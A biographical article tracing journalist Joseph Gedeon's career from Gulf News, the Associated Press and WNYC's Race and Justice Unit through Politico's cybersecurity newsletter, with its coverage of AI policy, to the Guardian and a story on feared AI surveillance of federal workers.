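# Joseph Gedeon's career in journalism: from Politico's cybersecurity newsletter to the Guardian

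## Education and early reporting jobs

Joseph Gedeon covers breaking news and politics for the Guardian in the United States. From June 2023 to November 2024 he wrote Morning Cybersecurity, Politico's weekday newsletter on cybersecurity policy for paying subscribers. Many of its readers work on legislation and regulation, and AI was entering their field at the time, so his career is of some interest to people who follow AI policy news. He came to the newsletter from general news, after stints in Dubai, at the Associated Press and in New York public radio.

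### Dubai, the Associated Press and Columbia

Most of the public information about Gedeon's first jobs comes from two short, undated biographies. One is *Joseph Gedeon*, his staff biography at Gothamist, a New York news site that publishes jointly with the public radio station WNYC. The other, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, dates from his time at Politico. He began his career in the Middle East, according to CEPA. His employer there was Gulf News, an English-language newspaper in Dubai, where he wrote features and general assignment stories, according to Gothamist. He speaks Arabic and French as well as English.

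Gedeon was a reporter and editor at the Associated Press. Gothamist lists his subjects there as misinformation, breaking news and statehouse politics, while CEPA lists only misinformation and politics. Neither gives years for the job, but Gothamist places it before his reporting for the site, which had begun by May 2021. CEPA also mentions reporting from Canada and the United Nations, but doesn't say which employers he did it for.

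The earliest firm dates come from the New York station WNYC. *Joseph Gedeon*, its list of broadcasts and articles that carry his name, begins on 7 November 2019 with a segment about Citrus County, Florida, where the county board had refused to renew a library's subscription to the New York Times and one commissioner had called the paper "fake news". Four more segments that year covered Chinese Americans who left the United States in the twentieth century, a threatened loss of $255 million in funding for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions, the indictment of Israel's prime minister, and the Saudi trial over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Another, in June 2020, was about how far the protests over George Floyd's killing would spread outside America. WNYC names neither the programme nor Gedeon's part in it, and his biographies don't mention this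 work. He could have done it before, during or after his time at the Associated Press.

He then took a master's degree at Columbia Journalism School in New York. Gothamist lists the degree as "M.A. Politics '21". Columbia designed the M.A. for journalists with some experience who want to study one subject in depth, and he had already worked in two newsrooms. He held the Gray Fellowship for International Reporting there, but Gothamist does not describe what he reported with it.

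### The Race and Justice Unit

By the time he finished at Columbia, he was reporting for WNYC and Gothamist's shared Race and Justice Unit. His earliest dated Gothamist story, which WNYC lists under 7 May 2021, covered a statewide report on the makeup of New York's courts. Most people in those courts are Black or Latino, and few of them appear before a judge of their own race or ethnicity.

He spent much of that summer covering the courts and the police. He followed the effort by the family of Eric Garner, whom New York police officers killed in 2014, to obtain a judicial inquiry into the city's handling of the case. WNYC lists three of his pieces on it from July 2021, the last about a judge's order that the president of the police union and the sergeant in charge at the scene testify. Mayor Bill de Blasio and other senior officials avoided questioning. That month he also covered the reopening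 of the immigration courts, Haitian New Yorkers after the assassination of Haiti's president, and the not-guilty plea of Thomas Barrack, an investor and ally of Donald Trump charged with illegal lobbying for the United Arab Emirates.

In September 2021, Gedeon worked on longer projects for two anniversaries. For the fiftieth anniversary of the uprising at Attica, the state prison where nearly 1,300 inmates seized control in 1971, he contributed to a series that included the recollections of three men held there at the time and a visit to the town around the prison. For the twentieth anniversary of the September 11 attacks, he worked on the third part of a series about the growth of the New York Police Department. It covered the department's infiltration of a Muslim charity in the years after the attacks and the effects on one man and the people around him. Two months later, he was credited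 on a radio segment about surveillance by software.

### The Oath Keepers records

Gedeon's best-documented early work is also the closest to cybersecurity, because it began with a hack of the Oath Keepers, a far-right, anti-government militia founded in 2009 that recruits soldiers and police officers. In September 2021, while federal prosecutors were pursuing members of the group over the 6 January attack on the US Capitol, a nonprofit called Distributed Denial of Secrets released a set of the militia's files that an anonymous hacker had obtained. The nonprofit publishes leaked data for journalists and researchers but does no hacking itself.

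Two of Gedeon's colleagues got to the hacked Oath Keepers files first. In On the Media's *How Hacked Records Revealed Oath Keepers Ties With Police Departments*, the WNYC reporter Micah Loewinger described downloading five gigabytes of emails, messages and membership logs. He and George Joseph, who covered the police, then looked up each of the more than 350 names with a New York address. Two appeared to be serving New York police officers. The reporters could not confirm that either man was a member and left their names out, but de Blasio still opened an investigation.

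Gedeon and a colleague did the same for New Jersey. Gothamist published their report, *Hacked Records Reveal Hundreds Of Oath Keepers Across New Jersey*, on 13 October 2021, according to George Washington University's Program on Extremism. More than 500 people in the data had New Jersey addresses. The reporters compared names, email addresses and home addresses from the list with news articles, social media and public databases of government employees, salaries and pensions. They then tried to reach every current or former law enforcement officer they identified. They also interviewed experts, including Jon Lewis (2021), a research fellow at the Program on Extremism.

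Roughly 20 entries matched police or corrections officers who had been active within the previous two years, including some in Jersey City and Paterson, two of the state's largest cities. Another 15 people had, or claimed to have, military experience. Seventeen more were current or former firefighters, emergency medical technicians or other first responders, according to their own accounts or name matches, and three others appeared on a federal payroll from 2020. These groups total about 55 people, or around a tenth of the New Jersey list. Some entries also listed useful skills, as the militia had encouraged recruits to do, and one person offered a "knowledge of computers and networking".

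Such a match shows only that somebody entered an officer's details in a form, and Gothamist told readers that the logs did not measure anyone's involvement. Most of the officers did not respond. A detective in the Hudson County Prosecutor's Office confirmed that he had filled in the form years earlier, but said he had wanted only an email subscription and had never met or spoken to anyone in the group. Mike German, a former FBI agent who had investigated far-right extremists, told the reporters that some people on the list might have misunderstood the organisation, and advised officials to look at each case separately.

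Gedeon gave his own account two days after publication in an interview with NJ Spotlight News, which PBS carried as *Hundreds in NJ alleged to have ties to anti-government militia* (2021). PBS credits him as co-writer without naming the other reporter, so his share of the matching is unclear. He said that he had started a couple of weeks earlier, "when we got a data dump", and that the reporters had been able to "independently verify" 20 police officers. The article is more careful, describing these as matches and including corrections officers in the figure. Gedeon was also blunter than the article about consequences, saying that he expected no repercussions because New Jersey had no state law to keep officers out of extremist groups, although the state attorney general had promised to look into the matter. In the article, the attorney general's office said that police departments could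 set their own rules on outside associations, within the limits of the First Amendment.

His forecast held up fairly well. More than a year later, Gothamist's *NY and NJ officers found on an Oath Keepers list* reported that four men on the list who worked for law enforcement and military agencies in the two states had kept their jobs and had not been disciplined. One had been investigating the militia as a police officer, his former commanding officer confirmed. This case supports the original article's caution, because infiltrators and recruits look the same in a membership log.

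This work gave Gedeon practical experience with stolen data less than two years before he was writing about cybersecurity policy. He had to decide how far to trust a file from an unknown hacker and how to check it against public records, and he had to phone people whose details a stranger had put online. Nothing suggests he had a cybersecurity beat in mind. The files had reached his newsroom through colleagues, and newspapers across the country were working on the same release.

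### The Takeaway and the move to Politico

Within days of the New Jersey report, Gedeon's local stories stopped and his name began to appear on national radio segments, often several a week. The first was a conversation with the Black Lives Matter organiser Alicia Garza, which WNYC lists under 22 October 2021. He very likely became a producer on The Takeaway, a daily news programme from WNYC and the audio distributor PRX, around then, although neither WNYC nor Gothamist dates the move. A producer on such a programme typically finds guests, prepares the host's questions and edits the recording, so the segments are much better evidence of the subjects he worked on than of his own reporting or opinions.

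About forty of them ran in three months. Some were on subjects he already knew, including an interview with a director of the documentary *Attica*, a segment on the debt relief that New York's taxi drivers had won through a hunger strike, and one on migrant workers at the world's fair in Dubai who reported unlivable wages and confiscated passports. Much of the rest covered the pandemic, abortion law and the Biden administration.

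The first visible coverage of AI in his work is a segment from 16 November 2021 on the Israeli military's use of facial recognition, software that compares a photograph of a face with a store of known faces. According to WNYC's summary, the programme involved photographing Palestinians "young and old" and matching the pictures to a database of images numbering well into the thousands. The segment was about policing and civil rights, which he had been covering all year, and it dealt with AI as a tool that soldiers used.

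On 9 December, eleven months before the 2022 congressional elections, the programme covered Spanish-language disinformation. The segment looked at the false political claims that Latino voters encounter before, during and after voting. Gedeon had already covered misinformation for the Associated Press. In WNYC's short description of the segment, the problem was still people writing and sharing falsehoods, with no mention of AI. Gedeon's later years on the newsletter included the 2024 presidential campaign, when deepfakes (realistic images, videos or voice recordings made or altered with AI) had become part of the same concern.

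The segment of 20 January 2022 was closer to the policy reporting he would do at Politico. Regulators had just scored what WNYC called "a major win" in their monopoly case against Facebook, and the segment covered what the ruling meant. Antitrust law, which limits monopolies, was one of the few ways the US government could restrain a large technology company. Listeners needed the legal question explained to understand the news. A specialist newsletter has to provide similar explanations every morning, though for readers who already know far more.

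The last of these segments, on President Biden's first year in office, aired the next day. Gedeon left The Takeaway and joined Politico at some point in the following fourteen months. He had done so by 24 March 2023, the date of POLITICO's *Canada's controversial nuclear waste plan* (2023), an episode of its energy podcast. In it he explained a Canadian proposal to bury containers of nuclear waste about 30 miles from the shore of Lake Huron. American lawmakers objected and had complained to Biden ahead of his visit to Canada that week. POLITICO's *The politics of North American nuclear waste*, which carries the same description of the episode, identifies him only as "a reporter for POLITICO". CEPA later called him a national security reporter, but by then he was also writing the newsletter, and it is not clear whether he held that title earlier.

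On 5 April 2023 Gedeon returned to his old programme to discuss the same story. He was the guest on The Takeaway's *North America has a Nuclear Waste Problem* (2023), an eleven-minute conversation that introduced him as a Politico reporter and a former producer of the show. This is why WNYC lists one more item under his name after a gap of more than a year. The staff had learned in February that WNYC's executives had decided to cancel the programme. The Takeaway's *Showing Some Appreciation to David Gebel* gives the show's last day as 2 June 2023, the month in which Gedeon began writing Morning Cybersecurity.

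## Writing Politico's cybersecurity newsletter, and how AI entered it

Morning Cybersecurity was part of POLITICO Pro, Politico's paid policy news service, but on Mondays Politico also sent it to non-subscribers as Weekly Cybersecurity and invited them to subscribe for the rest of the week. Gedeon would open with a joke and, on most Mondays, a list of the day's hearings and speeches. Several reported items followed, under headings such as "On the Hill" and "At the Agencies", and he ended with links to stories in other outlets. Blogs have reposted many of the Monday emails, so the newsletters of his that non-subscribers can read are mostly from Mondays.

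Each edition carried one reporter's byline, but colleagues wrote parts of the newsletter, chiefly Maggie Miller and John Sakellariadis, who also covered cybersecurity for Politico. Gedeon usually credited their passages with a phrase such as "as Maggie writes in". His byline therefore covers some reporting he did not do, including part of the AI coverage. When he was away, a colleague wrote the whole edition. Sakellariadis wrote the 11 December 2023 edition, *It's zero hour on 702* (2023), and a week later Gedeon told readers in *Cyber is now open season for investors* (2023) that he was back from vacation.

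Gedeon had taken on the newsletter in June of that year. In *Wagner and the troll factories* (2023), the edition of Monday 26 June, he called that week his first full one without holidays, so he had probably started slightly earlier in the month. Russia's Wagner mercenaries had just abandoned a revolt, and in his main item he asked what would become of the "troll factories", the online propaganda operations of their leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin. Andrei Soldatov, an expelled Russian journalist, told him that Prigozhin had kept his money and could carry on. In several later lead items, Gedeon also reported the cybersecurity side of a widely followed story, such as the war in Gaza or a NATO summit.

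### One Monday's edition

The last Monday edition under Gedeon's name, *This week's cyber hearings are next year's battles* (2024), went out on 18 November and is a good example of what the job involved. Republicans had just won the Senate, and Congress was back for the last weeks before they took control. Gedeon previewed three hearings and explained what each party wanted from them. Senator Richard Blumenthal's hearing on Chinese hacking was one of the Democrats' last chances to link the subject to oversight of large technology companies, while the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, favoured sanctions and export controls. A House hearing dealt with the Transportation Security Administration's approach to cybersecurity, including proposed rules for railways, pipelines and buses. Its Republican chairman thought the agency had not listened enough to the industry, but Gedeon pointed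 out that the American Gas Association, an industry group due to attend, had recently praised the proposal. The third hearing was on fraud committed with AI.

The preview was a forecast that he based mostly on witness lists and politicians' past statements. It could help a lobbyist or congressional aide decide which hearing to watch.

The edition also reported a breach at the Library of Congress, based on an internal notice Gedeon had obtained. Attackers had accessed emails between congressional offices and library staff from January to September 2024. The staff included the Congressional Research Service, whose correspondence with lawmakers ranges from routine questions to sensitive policy discussions. The library's communications director confirmed the breach to Gedeon. The library had fixed the vulnerability but was still working out which emails the attackers had reached.

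Another item covered a bill to coordinate overlapping federal cybersecurity rules and included an interview with Nicholas Leiserson, a White House cyber official. Leiserson cited a survey of large financial institutions in which senior security staff spent 30 to 50 per cent of their time on compliance. Sakellariadis helped with the edition, but Gedeon did not mark who wrote which passages.

The weakest item used figures that Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory gave the newsletter first. Between 2017 and 2022, Chinese researchers wrote about a fifth of the world's cybersecurity papers and American researchers 17 per cent, and eight of the ten most productive institutions were Chinese. Gedeon opened by writing that Chinese universities were "dominating the field's most influential work". His own figures contradict this, at least for the two countries as a whole, since the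 United States produced 31 per cent of the most-cited papers and China 25 per cent.

### Exclusives and the satellite contest

Gedeon credited one of his scoops with some effect on policy. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, adopted a rule that public companies must disclose serious cyberattacks, and Senate Republicans wanted to overturn it through a resolution. Gedeon was the first to report that the Biden administration was threatening a veto. He wrote in *Cyber's next chapter this election* (2024) that the threat was enough to make the resolution's sponsor, Senator Thom Tillis, give up. This is a reporter's account of his own story, and Tillis may have had other reasons.

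Most of his exclusives were smaller and seem to have come from people with something to announce. Gedeon's *Your home is watching you* (2024) was first to report the new job of Kemba Walden, the former acting national cyber director, on the day her institute opened. He was also first to report on letters from Senator Chuck Grassley that pressed federal agencies for answers about Chinese hacking. A specialist newsletter depends on this sort of access, which gives its readers the news a few hours early.

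In August 2023, he and Sakellariadis went to Las Vegas for two hacker conferences, and there he reported the kind of story he was best known for in these years, a scene with people doing something unusual. POLITICO's *For the first time, U.S. government lets hackers break into satellite* (2023) describes five teams at the DEF CON conference trying to take control of Moonlighter, a Space Force satellite in low orbit. Each team also had to defend a vulnerable system of its own against the others. The Air Force and Space Force had approved the attacks to find weaknesses before China or another adversary did. Politico ran the story on its main site on 11 August, and USC's *Articles Related to Election Cybersecurity* (2023), a weekly reading list, has it under Gedeon's name.

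Three days later, in *Hackers take their talents to space* (2023), Gedeon reported that an Italian team, mHACKeroni, had won the $50,000 first prize. He had also got into a closed session where hackers marked up draft security advice from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect networks and infrastructure. The session's rules forbade him to describe the document or attribute quotes to speakers, so his account was thin. He reported that people worried about the agency's own coding practices, a shortage of training, and companies that keep insecure features because customers like them.

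### AI as a matter for government

The newsletter covered AI before Gedeon began writing for it. AI was the main subject of Sakellariadis's *How hackers are saving AI* (2023), published on 1 May, about security specialists trying to keep chatbots from going wrong. It was the lead topic again later that month in POLITICO's *Spies, cyber experts brace for AI era* (2023). OpenAI had released ChatGPT only the previous November.

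AI was one subject among many in the newsletter under Gedeon. Fourteen Monday editions with his byline, about a fifth of the Mondays in his tenure, give a rough idea of how often it came up. Seven have an item or a substantial passage on AI, counting one on a cryptocurrency from OpenAI's chief executive. The other seven mention AI only in a link, an agenda line or a passing phrase. Gedeon's *Gallagher's farewell tour* (2024), for example, covered a congressman's retirement, the future of CISA and Chinese propaganda, and listed one panel discussion on AI governance.

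Most of the AI coverage was about what governments were doing or might do. One of the earliest examples ran in POLITICO in early October 2023. Representative Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on a House cybersecurity subcommittee, told the newsletter that he was taking lessons in AI from computer scientists and that his colleagues should do the same before they legislated. He advised them to begin at a keyboard and to avoid think-tank experts. State legislators had introduced 191 bills on AI that year, according to the software trade group BSA, and 14 had become law. The surviving copy has no byline, but it credits Miller with the next item, an obituary of Senator Dianne Feinstein, so the regular writer, Gedeon, probably wrote the Swalwell interview.

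His most detailed item on AI policy came at the end of that month. Politico had obtained a draft, more than 100 pages long, of President Biden's executive order on AI, and Gedeon (2023), in *The problem with Starlink in Gaza*, picked out the parts that mattered for security:

- Companies whose AI models could serve malicious purposes would report regularly to the Commerce Department on how they protected the technology from spies and sabotage.
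- Large cloud providers would tell the government whenever a foreign customer rented servers to train a large model.
- Regulators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, gas pipelines and the electric grid, would have three months to assess the risks of using AI there.
- The Department of Homeland Security would write guidelines for the operators and set up an advisory committee.

He quoted nobody and summarized the draft with hardly any argument about whether the measures would work. The summary was probably the useful part for people who had to prepare for the order.

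Only one of the fourteen editions, Gedeon's *AI seeps into international democracy conference* (2023), had AI as its headline subject, and that story was Miller's. The 20 November edition led with her report from the Halifax International Security Forum, a yearly meeting of officials and military leaders from democracies. AI had been missing from the forum's programme since at least 2019, but was now covered in part of a panel and some discussions over meals. Senator Mike Rounds said that it had come up in every meeting, while Senator Jim Risch, who was leading the same delegation, said that he had not had a single conversation about it. A second item reported that OpenAI had registered its first federal lobbyists, which another Politico newsletter, POLITICO Influence, had discovered.

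In 2024 he did more of the AI reporting himself. On 29 January he previewed a House hearing on how the Department of Veterans Affairs protected patients' data as it adopted AI. The department had an AI strategy from 2021 and was testing software that took medical notes for doctors. Since the last such hearing, nearly two years earlier, it had suffered at least seven data breaches, affecting more than 4,000 veterans. For Gedeon's *A new era for international cybercrime* (2024), he learned the contents of a briefing paper the department had given to committee staff, in which it promised to be careful about bias in AI systems. The promise was vague, but unlike much of the policy talk of the time, the item connected AI to specific past failures.

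By September Gedeon was covering AI governance at the United Nations. *Cyber is in the air (all week)* (2024) previewed a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, which 38 experts had worked on for a year. Vilas Dhar, a foundation president and member of the body, told him that the report would identify gaps in existing rules and make the case for governing AI globally. Gedeon quoted no one from outside the body.

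Senator John Hickenlooper organized the hearing on AI fraud that Gedeon covered in his last Monday edition. The witnesses were to include the mother of a deepfake victim, AI ethics researchers, and the leadership of Truepic, a company that authenticates content by showing where a picture or recording came from. Gedeon concluded from the list that Democrats were building a case for stronger consumer protection before they lost the Senate. He also expected "AI protection" to be one of the three main cyber issues of 2025, along with China and cybersecurity regulation.

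This emphasis on government comes partly from the format. A Monday edition previews the week for people who work on policy, and hearings and official reports are scheduled events. The paid editions from Tuesday to Friday may have had a different balance.

### Eye scans and screenshots

Two of his longer items concerned what technology companies might do with people's data. Gedeon's *Scan your eye for free money* (2023) led on 31 July with Worldcoin, the cryptocurrency that OpenAI's Sam Altman had launched within the previous week. People who joined let a shiny sphere scan their iris and received a "digital passport" and some of the currency. Worldcoin counted more than 2.1 million users at the time. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, warned that people can change most of what hackers steal, but not their bodies. She and Gedeon both spoke of stolen DNA, which is different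 from an iris scan.

The connection with AI was loose and consisted of Altman's involvement, a leak of ChatGPT users' payment details that March, and an FBI official's warning that criminals and foreign states were seeking American AI technology. Gedeon tried to sign up himself but found no sphere in the Washington area, and Worldcoin did not answer his questions about data.

The second item dealt more directly with AI. Microsoft was about to sell computers with Recall, an AI feature that regularly took pictures of the screen so users could find things they had done earlier. Senator Ron Wyden told the newsletter that the company was "incorporating spyware into Windows". Microsoft then made the feature optional and added encryption. Gedeon listed the changes in *Small town hospitals, big time problems* (10 June 2024) and, unusually, gave an opinion. He doubted that routinely recording people's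 screens was wise, and found the timing conspicuous because Microsoft's president was due before a House committee that Thursday.

### Attackers and defenders

Attackers' use of AI came up often, but usually in a sentence or two explaining why officials wanted a rule. The Swalwell item mentioned malicious code, phishing and disinformation, and the one on Biden's order mentioned cyberweapons and election deepfakes. None of the fourteen editions has a full item on a particular attack that used AI.

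Gedeon said more about this in PEN America's interview *National security reporter says American journalists could learn from Taiwan*, which he linked to in his 16 September 2024 edition. He said the false stories of 2018 and 2019, when he covered misinformation for the Associated Press, looked amateurish compared with those of the election campaign. Bot farms, the networks of automated accounts that post propaganda, had become "very heavily AI", and he saw their messages on every large social media platform.

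When asked whether fears about deepfakes and the election were valid or overblown, he said they were both. He said AI let propagandists target particular groups with false material and produce it faster than anyone could check it. But people were also more aware of deepfakes than before, he said, and regulators had begun to act, for instance after a robocall imitated Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary.

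He used Taiwan as evidence that disinformation had already affected elections. This fits poorly with his January report that Taiwan had fended off a Chinese campaign before its vote, with fast official rebuttals and fact-checkers who exposed deepfakes. Taiwan better supports his other point, that a prepared public can limit the damage.

His coverage just before the American election was restrained about AI. Gedeon's *Election's eve* (2024), published on 4 November, described a series of false videos and stories, many linked to Russia, including a video of Haitian migrants supposedly voting illegally in Georgia. He called the videos fake but did not say they were made with AI. The newsletter mentions AI as a tool for attackers only in a link to another outlet's story, about researchers who had shown that scammers could abuse OpenAI's voice technology for financial fraud. Two weeks later, though,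 he wrote of "the summer's wave of AI-generated campaign disinformation" without giving an example.

Gedeon wrote least about the use of AI in defence. Swalwell said that AI helped defenders see attacks sooner and isolate them. Biden's draft order told the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to start pilot projects within six months that would use AI to find and fix weaknesses in government systems. Gedeon covered this in a single paragraph and did not mention the projects again in any of the fourteen editions. Security companies were already selling such tools, and one, SentinelOne, had advertised its AI products in his edition of 26 June 2023.

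### Departure

Gedeon left Politico for the Guardian in November 2024. In the Monday edition of 25 November, *China is everywhere all at once*, Miller (2024) wrote that he had "flown the nest" and that she and Sakellariadis would take turns until their editor found a new writer, and apologised that they might not match his banter. Sakellariadis (2024) wrote the next Monday's edition, *The holiday cyber sprint*. Roush (2025), in *Politico taps Nickel to cover cybersecurity*, reported on 13 March that Dana Nickel, until then a digital producer at Politico, was writing the newsletter.

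## The move to the Guardian and AI in his reporting there

Gedeon's first day at the Guardian is not public. He had left Politico by 25 November 2024, and his earliest bylined Guardian article with a confirmed date appeared on 10 April 2025. It is also the only Guardian article about AI confirmed as his.

His exact title is unconfirmed too, but his recent work looks like that of a breaking news and politics reporter rather than a technology journalist. Journalist.net, a media-monitoring site, lists 39 Guardian stories under his name from June to August 2026. The site compiles its profiles from public sources and makes mistakes, such as placing him in the United Kingdom although he covers American politics for the Guardian's US operation.

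None of the 39 stories is about AI. Eight deal at least partly with the Democratic Senate primary in Michigan, and many of the others with the war in Iran or the nomination of Todd Blanche as attorney general. Five are live blogs, which a newspaper updates through the day. Some pieces are less tied to the day's news, including one on how Americans were coping with the costs of the war.

Two of the stories are close to his old cybersecurity beat. In one, the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign academic partnerships, mostly with Chinese institutions, or risk losing federal funding. In the other, President Trump fired the last members of the Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that certifies voting systems. The list covers only three months, so he may have written about AI earlier in 2026 or in the rest of 2025.

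### Breaking news and the technology beat

Gedeon's work at the Guardian is probably similar to the role described in *Breaking News Reporter* (2026), the paper's advertisement for a job in Washington, posted on 26 May 2026, long after he had joined. The reporter would write daily political stories for editors in New York and Washington, help with the live blog and cover other subjects when the New York desk needed it. The job also required "swift, meaningful aggregation", which means quickly retelling and crediting what other outlets have found. Applicants needed two to three years of digital reporting experience and a broad knowledge of American news, but no specialist subject.

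A breaking news reporter usually gets an AI story once it has become political news, while a technology reporter can spend weeks on an AI company and write about a new model because of what it can do. In July 2025, for example, Fortune reported that someone had used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The FBI had already warned that spring of fake texts and AI-generated voice messages impersonating senior officials. A politics desk would cover such impersonations even if the voice software were not new.

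Other Guardian journalists cover AI as a subject in itself. Patriotic Millionaires' *Samantha Oltman* identifies Oltman as the paper's editor of AI and the future of work. Nick Robins-Early wrote about the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Reporters who aggregate news can also leave the AI part of a story for others to report. On 29 May 2025, the Washington news site NOTUS revealed that a report from the health secretary, Robert F Kennedy Jr, cited studies that did not exist. The Guardian's *RFK Jr's 'Maha' report found to contain citations to nonexistent studies* (2025) retold the findings the same day. The archived text has no byline, so it can't be counted as Gedeon's, but it is the kind of story the advertisement describes. Harold J Farber, a pediatric specialist, told NOTUS that he never wrote a paper credited to him, and Virginia Commonwealth University confirmed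 the same about another researcher, Robert L Findling. The health department did not immediately respond to the Guardian.

Two versions of that article, about 20 hours apart, do not mention AI. The next day, Tuquero (2025) reported in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* that experts saw the invented titles and misdescribed papers as hallmarks of AI generation. The government replaced the fake citations in an updated report. According to Futurism, the government's spokesman called them "minor citation and formatting errors".

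### AI monitoring of federal workers

Gedeon's confirmed AI story was about the Department of Government Efficiency, or Doge, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in the first months of Trump's second term. He wrote it with Matt Berg, and the Guardian produced it jointly with What a Day, a newsletter from the podcast company Crooked Media. *Federal Workers Fear Musk's 'Efficiency' Agency Is Using AI to Spy on Them* relied on emails and the accounts of government staff.

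A senior official at the Department of Veterans Affairs warned employees by email that someone was secretly recording virtual meetings, and that anyone unhappy with Trump's decisions should be careful about voicing their opinions. Gedeon had already covered the department's data breaches and its plans for AI in his newsletter. IT workers at the State Department spoke of newly installed software for monitoring computers there. Managers at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration told some workers in February to watch what they said on calls, according to an employee whose account Common Dreams repeated.

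The clearest claim about AI concerned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to Tech Policy Press, organizations that work with the agency had warned their staff that an AI tool was monitoring their meetings and phone calls with it. One email said the tool analysed the recordings, but its author did not know whether Doge or the agency was doing the analysis.

This is fairly weak evidence that the monitoring took place. The EPA warning came from outside the agency, and its author was unsure of a basic fact. The Veterans Affairs email is stronger evidence because a senior official there wrote it, but it was about recording. Still, the emails show that people in and around several agencies took the possibility seriously enough to warn others in writing. The headline was suitably careful in saying that workers "fear" AI spying, and the line beneath it said only that Doge "may be"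 recording meetings.

The EPA told the two outlets that it was not recording meetings, but did not address whether it was using an AI tool. It later confirmed that it was "looking at AI to better optimize agency functions and administrative efficiencies", and denied using AI in personnel decisions made with Doge. These statements could all be true even if the agency had software that monitored calls live.

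A day before Berg and Gedeon's article, Fortune had covered reports that Doge was using AI to look for anti-Trump sentiment among federal workers. Sarah Block, an employment lawyer, told the magazine that the government "may have always been able to look at your email", but she considered the present situation unprecedented. Musk had also been open about wanting to hand large parts of the government to AI, which made the workers' suspicions more plausible. Berg and Gedeon mainly added the emails and the accounts from other agencies.

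The story helped prompt an investigation by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a group that campaigns for privacy rights. EPIC (2025) announced on 2 May 2025 that it had opened an investigation that week into the alleged surveillance, citing both Reuters and the Guardian. It said the two outlets had reported that workers at the EPA and Veterans Affairs "were being surveilled" for their views of Trump and Musk, which is firmer than the Guardian's own wording.

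In the article, Gedeon reports the fears of workers and officials, not his own opinion of AI. He has made no known public statement of his own about AI since he joined the Guardian. His earlier remarks to PEN America were about deepfakes and election propaganda, and he gave no view there on the risks of AI in general.
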